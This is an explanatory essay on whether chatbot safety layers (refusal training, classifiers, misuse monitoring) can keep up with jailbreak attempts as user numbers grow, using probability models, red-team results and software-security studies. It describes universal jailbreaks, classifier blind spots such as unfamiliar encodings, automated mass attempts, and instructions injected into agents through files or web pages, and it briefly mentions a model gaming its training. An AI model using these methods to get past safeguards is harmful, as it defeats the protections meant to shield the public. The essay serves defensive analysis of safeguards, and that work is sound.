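# Can chatbot safeguards keep pace with public access to frontier AI models?

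## What are a chatbot's safety rules, and how many people can test them?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini answers typed requests using a large language model, an AI system that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. All three companies offer the public frontier models, which are among the most capable models available at the time. Such a model can write software, explain a laboratory procedure or look for weak points in a company's network. Most people who ask for these things have good reasons, but a few do not, so developers add safeguards, technical measures to stop a model from helping with prohibited uses.

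Users keep finding ways around the safeguards, which developers then repair. The worry is that each release lets more people look for weaknesses, and that developers will fall behind in fixing them.

### What a developer forbids

Some prohibitions are easy to state, but others are harder because much dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, a security engineer protecting a network has to find its weak points, just as an intruder does.

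Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four categories. The safeguards should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays) or sabotaging a water plant. For now, Anthropic also blocks high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a client hires a professional to break into the client's own systems. The professional has permission and a criminal doesn't, but both ask for the same things, so the company wants better controls on identity before it allows such requests. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools would find anyway, often pass, though Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution. Benign work, such as debugging and log analysis, should pass.

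Anthropic's rule on software flaws depends on what other models can do. The company wants to stop Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models would miss it. So in principle, a forbidden request could become allowed because a competitor released a better model.

### One request, several layers

If a user asks Fable 5 for working ransomware, the first obstacle is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline prohibited requests. The model learns a tendency to refuse from examples, so it is least reliable on requests that do not resemble them. Refusal training sometimes fails even when the user tries no tricks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models answered some malicious requests directly.

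The request also has to pass a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic explained when it revised its biology safeguards that staff describe the allowed and restricted content, develop training data from that description, and train the classifier on the data. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

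A developer may build an input classifier for one category of misuse, such as biological weapons, and leave other categories much more exposed. A small classifier can also fail on text that the larger model handles well. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a language or encoding that the classifier cannot process.

A user may also describe ransomware in words that sound innocent, so developers run an output classifier, which checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Dangerous code is hard to detect because it often looks ordinary. Backup software also encrypts files, for example, and a fragment of code does not show what the user will do with it.

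The remaining layer works after the fact. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes analysing past use for patterns of misuse, and some developers try to detect and ban malicious users. A reviewer who reads a month of an account's conversations may recognise a harmful project that no single message revealed. By then, however, the user already has the answers, and a ban may not stop them from opening another account.

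Anthropic concedes that none of these layers is a perfect defence alone, so it combines them, a strategy that engineers call defence in depth. If refusal training and the two classifiers each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one request in a thousand would get through all three. But attackers search for wording that defeats all the layers at once, and the one-in-a-thousand estimate does not apply to that wording.

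Stricter safeguards also produce more false positives, harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wide band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic, the first version of its classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%; the next version has a much lower refusal rate. A developer could stop every jailbreak by blocking every request, so a safeguard's catch rate means little without its false positive rate.

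### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most, partly because a serious attack usually takes several steps and a broad technique is more likely to work for all of them.

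Anthropic also recognises minor jailbreaks, which only get through blocked requests that fall in the safety margin and were probably harmless. The distinction is reasonable, and also convenient for developers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. The industry has no agreed scale of severity, so any count of jailbreaks depends a good deal on the standard used by whoever makes it.

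### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary bug

Jailbreaks differ from the ordinary software flaws that companies have decades of practice in repairing. Suppose a program has a simple bug that lets it accept a password longer than the space reserved for it. A programmer can find where the program should check the length, add the check, and confirm that the program now rejects over-long passwords, whatever characters they contain.

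A language model's behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical parameters adjusted together during training, and no single parameter contains the rule against ransomware. When a jailbreak works, the developer therefore has no faulty line of code to delete. It can train the model or a classifier on examples of the attack and hope that this also works against similar attacks.

Retraining can make the system block a known attack, but there are practically unlimited ways to phrase a request. A rewording may still get through because it differs just enough from the requests the system now blocks, or because the retraining didn't affect requests like it. Making the system block a wider range of requests stops more attacks, but also blocks more harmless requests.

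Anthropic makes the same comparison in a footnote to its account of Fable 5, saying that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic benefits when people expect less of its safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, also reported universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, in a study of models released up to October 2025.

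A programmer can often show that a particular security hole is closed, whereas a model's developer can usually report only how often the attacks it tried now fail. The difference is one of degree, because software patches fail too and familiar kinds of bug keep appearing in new programs.

### How many people have access

At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million in March 2026, and by the end of August it was claiming over a billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The latest count is about 1.2 billion, a twelvefold rise in roughly three years, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

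Google's chatbot has grown quickly too. Google reported over 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app for the third quarter of 2025, then 750 million on its *Q4 earnings call*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) follows the company's figures through to October 2026.

| Date of figure | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | – |
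| March 2025 | 500 million | – |
| August 2025 | nearly 700 million | – |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | over 650 million |
| Early 2026 | over 900 million | over 750 million |
| July 2026 | – | 950 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | – |
| October 2026 | – | over 1 billion |
| December 2026 | about 1.2 billion | – |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts. Both totals are probably too high as well. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, which OpenAI acknowledges in its own research.

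Estimates of how many people can test the newest safeguards need a bigger discount, because many users cannot reach the strongest models. Rijo reports that since 9 October 2026 free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three models they used to offer, and that consumers need a paid plan for Gemini 4 Argon. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026 after a suspension, it included the model in paid plans for a week and then charged for it by use. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts, or about one for every twelve weekly users. Counting only subscribers would shrink ChatGPT's pool of possible testers by more than nine tenths, but the remaining pool would still be about as large as ChatGPT's entire audience in 2023.

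Headcounts miss other ways in which access has widened. Advertising now helps pay for ChatGPT's free tier, so a user needs no budget to start experimenting with the models on offer there. Programming interfaces (APIs) let outside developers build a model into their own products, and let anyone with an account send requests automatically instead of typing them. Companies measure this traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. OpenAI's interface handled 200 million tokens a minute in 2023, by Altman's figures, and more than 15 billion by March 2026. Google's went from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion in the year to October 2026. Tokens are a poor guide to the number of people, because one large customer can outweigh a great many casual users. The interfaces matter for another reason: the UK AI Security Institute warns that those which omit some safeguards, or which let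 customers train a model further, may open weaknesses that are hard to close. (Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, fall outside all these counts.)

Jailbreaking an agent may let it take a harmful action itself, whereas a jailbroken chatbot only produces text that somebody still has to act on. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that carry out tasks through a user's connected apps. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI built them to ask before sensitive steps such as changing a password or permanently deleting data. OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

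### What "keeping pace" could mean

The strictest reading of "keep pace" is that nobody can jailbreak the model. Developers have already failed to meet that standard, and Anthropic, for one, does not promise to meet it.

A looser reading is that fewer jailbreaks work at any given moment. This depends on two quantities, the rate at which people find new jailbreaks and the time for which each one keeps working. If conditions are fairly steady, the average number in working order is simply

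N = r × T

where r is the number of new jailbreaks per month and T is their average lifetime in months. Queueing theorists call this Little's law. With invented numbers, 20 discoveries a month and a lifetime of half a month give 10 working jailbreaks at a time. If a larger public doubles the rate of discovery, the developer has to halve the lifetime just to stay where it was, or else make new jailbreaks harder to find. The formula treats jailbreaks as separate, countable things, which is awkward when a rewording of an old one may or may not count as new.

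It also treats them all as equally bad. A third meaning of keeping pace is that the jailbreaks that work cause less harm. Anthropic and industry partners have drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. The score rises with how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easy it is to obtain.

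Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious when no other tool could find it. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Defenders caught up, so the potential harm fell without anyone patching the model. The UK AI Security Institute hopes for a similar effect more broadly. It argues that imperfect safeguards on the most capable models can still delay cheap, widespread misuse and give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer".

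If keeping pace is measured by harm, a developer could keep pace while some jailbreaks still work. It could also fall behind even with fewer working jailbreaks, if each remaining one gives users access to a much more capable model.

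## Why would more users mean more jailbreaks?

Any single attempt to get past a chatbot's safeguards has a small chance of working. More users make more attempts, and the attempts are also more varied because users differ in language, profession and patience. With enough attempts, even a very rare failure of the safeguards is almost certain to happen. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing and looks useless, but works after perhaps a million attempts by the public.

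The arithmetic is sound. It is less clear that a growing audience makes many more attempts of the kind that matter.

### Rare failures and many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The table gives the result for two safeguards, one ten times as strong as the other.

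| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if p is 1 in 10 million | If p is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 63% |

The stronger safeguard has the same percentages one row lower because they depend only on p × n. If attempts grow tenfold, the developer has to make each one a tenth as likely to succeed to keep the risk the same.

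Failures this rare are also hard to find before release. A tester who makes 10,000 attempts against a safeguard that fails once in 10 million has a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million, the tester would need to make about 30 million attempts without seeing a failure.

Experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then answer it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, and collected 10,000 answers to each request. With the randomness removed and one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 random answers, it gave at least one harmful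 answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, because a frontier model behind safety classifiers has much better protection.

A jailbreak has to work again when someone else tries it, so one harmful answer obtained by luck doesn't count. For the worked example to be about jailbreaks, p must be the chance that an attempt finds a reusable technique, which is presumably much smaller than the chance that it gets a single harmful answer.

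### Adding the repairs

So far nobody has repaired anything. Little's law brings in the repairs through T, a jailbreak's average lifetime in months. The number of new jailbreaks per month is the monthly attempts, A, multiplied by the chance per attempt, so the number working at one time is

N = A × p × T

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a new jailbreak, the earlier example, with 20 discoveries a month and 10 working jailbreaks, corresponds to 200 million attempts a month. If attempts grow tenfold and patching still takes half a month, 100 jailbreaks will work at a time. The developer could get back to 10 by patching each jailbreak in a day and a half, or by making each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed. It could also combine the two, for example by making each attempt a quarter as likely to succeed and patching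 in six days.

Jailbreaks that nobody reports count toward the average time until a patch, and they can account for most of it. Suppose the developer hears about 19 of the 20 jailbreaks discovered each month and patches each within a quarter of a month, while the finder of the twentieth keeps it secret and uses it for a year. About 17 jailbreaks then work at any time, and 12 of them are secret. If the developer patched twice as fast, the total would fall by only two or three.

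Eliminating working jailbreaks entirely is harder still. If people discover jailbreaks at random moments, and an average of one works at any given time, at least one will work 63% of the time. To have none 90% of the time, the developer would need an average of about 0.1, a hundredth of the 10 in the example.

The model also assumes that attackers never run out of jailbreaks to find. If a system had only a few weaknesses, further attempts would mostly turn up the same ones, and the number of working jailbreaks would level off no matter how many people tried.

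### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

If a developer knew before release how likely each jailbreak attempt was to succeed, it could judge whether its safeguards were good enough for the expected traffic. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to estimate this risk from a few hundred test queries in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Their method uses the fact that a model is more likely to comply with some of the requests it refuses than with others. A model that refuses a request may have had a one in a thousand chance of complying, or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure it by collecting many answers to the same query. They can also measure it with less computation by using the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely one particular harmful answer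 was.

The riskiest query in a set of 1,000 is usually riskier than the riskiest in a set of 100. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how such maximums grow. The researchers turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. They then assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximums of large samples tend towards. In such a tail,

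log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative, which is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it, and read off the score that only one query in n should exceed. That score, turned back into a probability, is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the Gumbel assumption, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Testers could forecast this rise from a test of 1,000 queries, even though such a test could easily produce no harmful answers.

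The researchers tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries designed to get each question answered. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest.

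| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries whose chance exceeds a set threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one of n answers is harmful | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means wrong by a factor of 10 and 1.7 means wrong by a factor of about 50. The bottom row is closest to the worked example, except that each query has its own probability. For that row, the researchers considered up to 500,000 queries and found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work.

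Forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and query volumes tested, 72% of forecasts came that close. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. In most of the misses, the probabilities were so small that the absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer that underestimates the risk may release a model too early.

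Nearly all these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence or one keyword. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time. Angell and colleagues have since found a way to make this kind of measurement with fewer answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and correct mathematically for the alteration. They can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The technique requires access to the model's parameters, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside testers usually can't.

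Deployed models process billions of queries a day, so a forecast for a single day would extend the line thousands of times further than Jones and colleagues could check, though they expect it to hold. A more serious limitation is that they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts may fail when deployment brings a rare kind of input that the test lacked. A new jailbreak is such an input almost by definition. I would therefore treat the forecasts as estimates of how often known kinds of attack will succeed at scale, and as likely underestimates once people invent new ones.

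In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in conversations from its predecessor and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. However, they set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, which is 300 times the rate of a failure that happens once in 10 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. The simulation works well for measuring everyday misbehaviour, but it would probably miss the rare failures that make people worry about a larger audience.

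### Attempts differ, and influence each other

The chance of success varies widely between real attempts, although the worked example treats it as constant. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, without any trickery. The wording alone could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, one request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer as first written and a 19% chance in its most successful rewording. This supports the argument about variety, since a thousand people who each phrase a request in their own way may be more likely to get a harmful answer than one person who repeats the same sentence a thousand times.

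Variation also changes the arithmetic. If every prohibited request were equally hard to unlock, the share still unbroken after N attempts at each would fall exponentially, as e^(−pN). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the difficulty vary between requests and derived a slower decline:

share still unbroken ≈ C × N^(−α)

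where C and α depend on the model, the attack and the set of requests. With α at 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. The easy requests give way quickly and the stubborn ones take far longer. From 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method.

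Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula. In tests on five open-weight models, the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli proposes an alternative in which the exponent rises slowly. If so, anyone who fits a fixed α to a small test will underestimate how many requests eventually succeed. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations from small tests, even when they are reassuring.

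Both analyses assume that attempts are independent, but in practice they aren't. Many users paste in a prompt they found online, and a thousand copies of a blocked prompt may test the safeguard little more than one copy would. Suppose 10 million attempts consist of 100,000 different prompts with 100 copies of each, and all copies of a prompt succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success in the worked example then drops from 63% to 1%. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who notices which wording came closest to getting an answer starts the next attempt with better odds.

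### How many users are probing?

Most people use chatbots for tasks like writing emails or doing homework, and never test the safeguards. The number of jailbreak attempts is the number of users multiplied by the share who test the safeguards and by the average number of attempts each of them makes. That share may fall as the audience grows, because early adopters tend to be curious about a technology's limits. If 1% of the first 100 million users test the safeguards, but only 0.1% of the next 900 million do, the number of people testing them less than doubles while the number of users grows tenfold.

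How often jailbreaks succeed depends heavily on the share of messages that are attacks. No developer seems to have published that share, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day and each attack has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. An attack would succeed about every ten days if one message in a thousand were an attack, but only about every 27 years if one in a million were.

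*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) is the largest public study of real conversations, but it gives only a rough idea of how often users attempt jailbreaks. About 5% of its 2.2 million conversations contained toxic messages from the user, and the study counted these conversations as successful jailbreaks if the chatbot's reply was toxic too. By that standard, an insult can count as an attack, while a polite request for ransomware does not. The 5% figure is also not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because the collection includes conversations from two hacking conferences and from a website where people shared their wildest chats.

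The same study contains evidence against an endless arms race. The jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, length and readability. Users' messages did not become more complex or more toxic over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic after an update in June 2023. Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are stuck at a certain level of sophistication and that developers can get ahead of them. That may well be right about typical users of those older models, but the findings are weaker evidence about rare successful attempts against modern systems, because one skilled attacker among millions of users would barely affect the averages.

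Developers publish how often their classifiers flag traffic, but these rates mostly reflect how broadly the classifiers are set to flag, so they are a poor measure of jailbreaking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic. That system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also flags some harmless requests and misses any attack that fools it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, far more than people trying to build weapons could plausibly account for. In Anthropic's tests, retraining Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, without users having to behave any differently.

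### Skill and automation

Even an accurate count of the people probing a chatbot would give a bored teenager the same weight as a professional security researcher. Tests with paid attackers suggest how misleading that is. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them.

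| Version of the classifiers | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| Reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | about 113,000 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

These rates are roughly a hundred times the 1 in 10 million in the worked example, but they are imprecise because each version had only two to 13 discoveries. The participants were persistently trying to break the system, so their rate is a poor guide to the average user's. In more than half a million queries, nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer in as much detail as an undefended model. A small number of expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

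Researchers often measure the effort behind attacks in hours of skilled work. For the earlier test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. These hours are evidently hard to count even in an organised programme, and nobody has a figure for the general public.

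More attempts can partly make up for less skill. Jones and colleagues had a cheap model and an expensive one write attack queries on the same budget. The budget covered 10 to 100 times as many queries from the cheap model, and in many cases its best query was about as dangerous as the expensive model's best.

With automation, the number of attempts also no longer depends on the number of people. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can run thousands of attempts in parallel until one works. A program that sends one request per second takes 116 days to make 10 million attempts, but a hundred such programs take little more than a day. Developers can notice this traffic and ban the accounts, so the attacker has to spread out the requests or pay for new accounts. Even so, one determined person with a modest budget can make more attempts than all the casual users in a large city.

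User counts are a poor measure of the pressure on safeguards. Whether a release reaches the comparatively few people with the skill and motivation to attack it probably matters more, and many of them are likely to be among the first to sign up. If so, moving from a closed trial to a public launch adds much more risk than growing from 900 million users to a billion.

### New features, same attackers

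Developers keep adding features to chatbots, which can make new jailbreaks possible even if the number of attackers stays the same. A model that accepts images can receive a prohibited request as a picture, which a classifier trained on text may not be able to read. An agent with tools can receive instructions in a file or on a web page, written by someone who has no account with the service.

In the illustrative model, each feature has its own chance of failure, and the jailbreaks found in each add up. Suppose attackers make 10 million attempts a month on ordinary text, where 1 in 10 million succeeds, so they find one jailbreak a month on average. The developer then adds a feature with less thoroughly tested safeguards, where 1 in 100,000 attempts succeeds. If attackers move just 1% of their attempts to the new feature, they find about two jailbreaks a month. Features can also be used together,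 so a developer with ten features has 45 pairs to test.

Some evidence suggests that tools are hard to test in advance. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues made their largest error on calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training process. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. Changes in what users asked mattered much less, and with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The study is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because it measured misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. But a developer that cannot reproduce how its tools behave in use will also have trouble estimating how often attacks through those tools succeed.

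A developer has more control over its features than over its users' curiosity. It can hold back a new tool or offer it to a small group first, though attackers will keep probing the rest of the system. Competition discourages this, because the features that give attackers new places to probe are often the ones customers are waiting for.

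## Do more testers help the defender as much as the attacker?

Many programmers believe that software is safer when many people use it. Users report the flaws they run into, and maintainers fix them, which leaves fewer for criminals to find. If chatbots work the same way, gaining users helps the developer as well as the attackers.

The formula N = A × p × T treats p, the chance that an attempt finds a new jailbreak, as constant no matter how many jailbreaks the developer has patched. Researchers in software security have argued for more than twenty years about whether testing lowers p, and how fast.

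### Equal help in an ideal world

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a model from reliability engineering to settle, for an idealised case, a dispute about open-source software. Supporters said that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow", and opponents replied that attackers could be among those looking.

Suppose a random test has a chance E_i of triggering bug i, so that the bug survives t tests undetected with probability e^(−E_i t). Testers find the common bugs first and programmers remove them, so the remaining bugs are increasingly rare. If the bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find, the chance that the next test finds one is roughly

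p(t) = Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. After ten times as much testing, the next test is a tenth as likely to find anything.

If the company hides its source code, every bug becomes λ times harder to find, so an attacker needs λ times as many tests to find a given one. But the friendly testers faced the same difficulty and removed fewer bugs, so the two effects cancel and the attacker's chance of finding a bug per test is still K/t. Opening the system up therefore helps attack and defence equally.

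The same formula can describe a growing audience, provided the developer hears about every discovery and repairs it quickly. On these assumptions, growth causes a sharp but mostly temporary rise in discoveries. Suppose that a year after launch people are finding 20 jailbreaks a month, and the audience suddenly grows tenfold. Discoveries jump to 200 a month, then fall to about 18 a month a year later, compared with 10 if the audience had stayed the same size.

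### A million rare bugs

A year earlier, *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) had given a much gloomier example. In it, a large program contains a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Because there are a million bugs to find, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one.

In 10 million hours of testing, the defender finds about 10,000 bugs. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. (Anderson's paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are ten times too high given its premises, but its argument still holds with the corrected figures.) Although the defender has done 10,000 times as much work, the attacker still gets in 99 times out of 100. The defender would need almost 700 million hours to have an even chance of finding the attacker's bug.

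The result depends on the program having many bugs that are each hard to find. If it had only 1,000 bugs, each taking a million hours to find, it would fail just as often before any fixes, but the defender would almost certainly have found the attacker's bug first.

The answer also depends on how much testing each side does. The table multiplies both sides' testing hours by the same factor and assumes the defender fixes everything it finds before the attack.

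| Testing by both sides | Bugs the attacker finds in the original program | Of those, bugs the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | about 1,000 | 0.05 |

At first, the attacker benefits almost in proportion to the amount of testing. The attacker starts to do worse only after the defender has found most of the bugs, and the defender's position then improves very fast. So adding testers to the same program can help the attacker early on and the defender later.

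In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both invest more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the answer varied widely across the military scenarios they compared, with missiles among the technologies that probably favour attack. It also gives a biological example, in which even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. If a jailbreak produces such a design, patching the chatbot afterwards does not counter the toxin.

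AI may help software defenders find flaws faster than human testers could. In 2026, six weeks after Anthropic launched its cybersecurity model Mythos and a project for using it defensively, researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. These flaws were in ordinary programs, though, and a developer cannot repair a jailbreak in the same way.

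### Does finding flaws use them up?

To reach the bottom of the table, defenders have to exhaust the supply of flaws. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) looked for signs of depletion in a public database of software vulnerabilities. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, the rate of discovery showed no statistically significant decline. Rescorla pooled all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities and, using assumptions that favoured depletion, estimated that the supply of flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years. But the data were also compatible with no depletion.

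Rescorla then asked whether someone who finds a flaw should report it. At the time, a report usually led to a patch and a public announcement, and attackers went after everyone who had not yet installed the patch. Call the damage from those attacks C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless a criminal finds the same flaw, in which case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, followed by the public ones. If the chance of such a rediscovery is p_r, reporting reduces the expected damage only when

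p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the public attacks do ten times as much damage as the secret ones, reporting does more good than harm only if p_r exceeds 91%. With an almost inexhaustible supply of flaws, p_r would be tiny, so reporting would do more harm than good.

The calculation is different for a chatbot. Rescorla noted that either automatic patching or fixing a flaw without announcing it would change the balance, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can do both without users having to install anything. If this reduced the public damage to a tenth of the secret damage, reporting would be worthwhile whenever p_r exceeded 9%. Open-weight models don't have this advantage, because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

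Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) provides some evidence on p_r for ordinary software. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited finders for 182 vulnerabilities, and at least 14 of these, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. That is probably an underestimate, because to be counted, a second finder generally had to report the flaw before Microsoft released a patch, which usually took less than three months. Ozment suggests several reasons why people find the same flaws, including similar tools and a rush to try each newly discovered type of attack. Both seem at least as likely among people who jailbreak chatbots.

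The best evidence for depletion comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced when each of 140 vulnerabilities had entered the code. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws that had been there from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The researchers could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the fall may reflect waning interest. But a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox and also found that both became less vulnerable with age.

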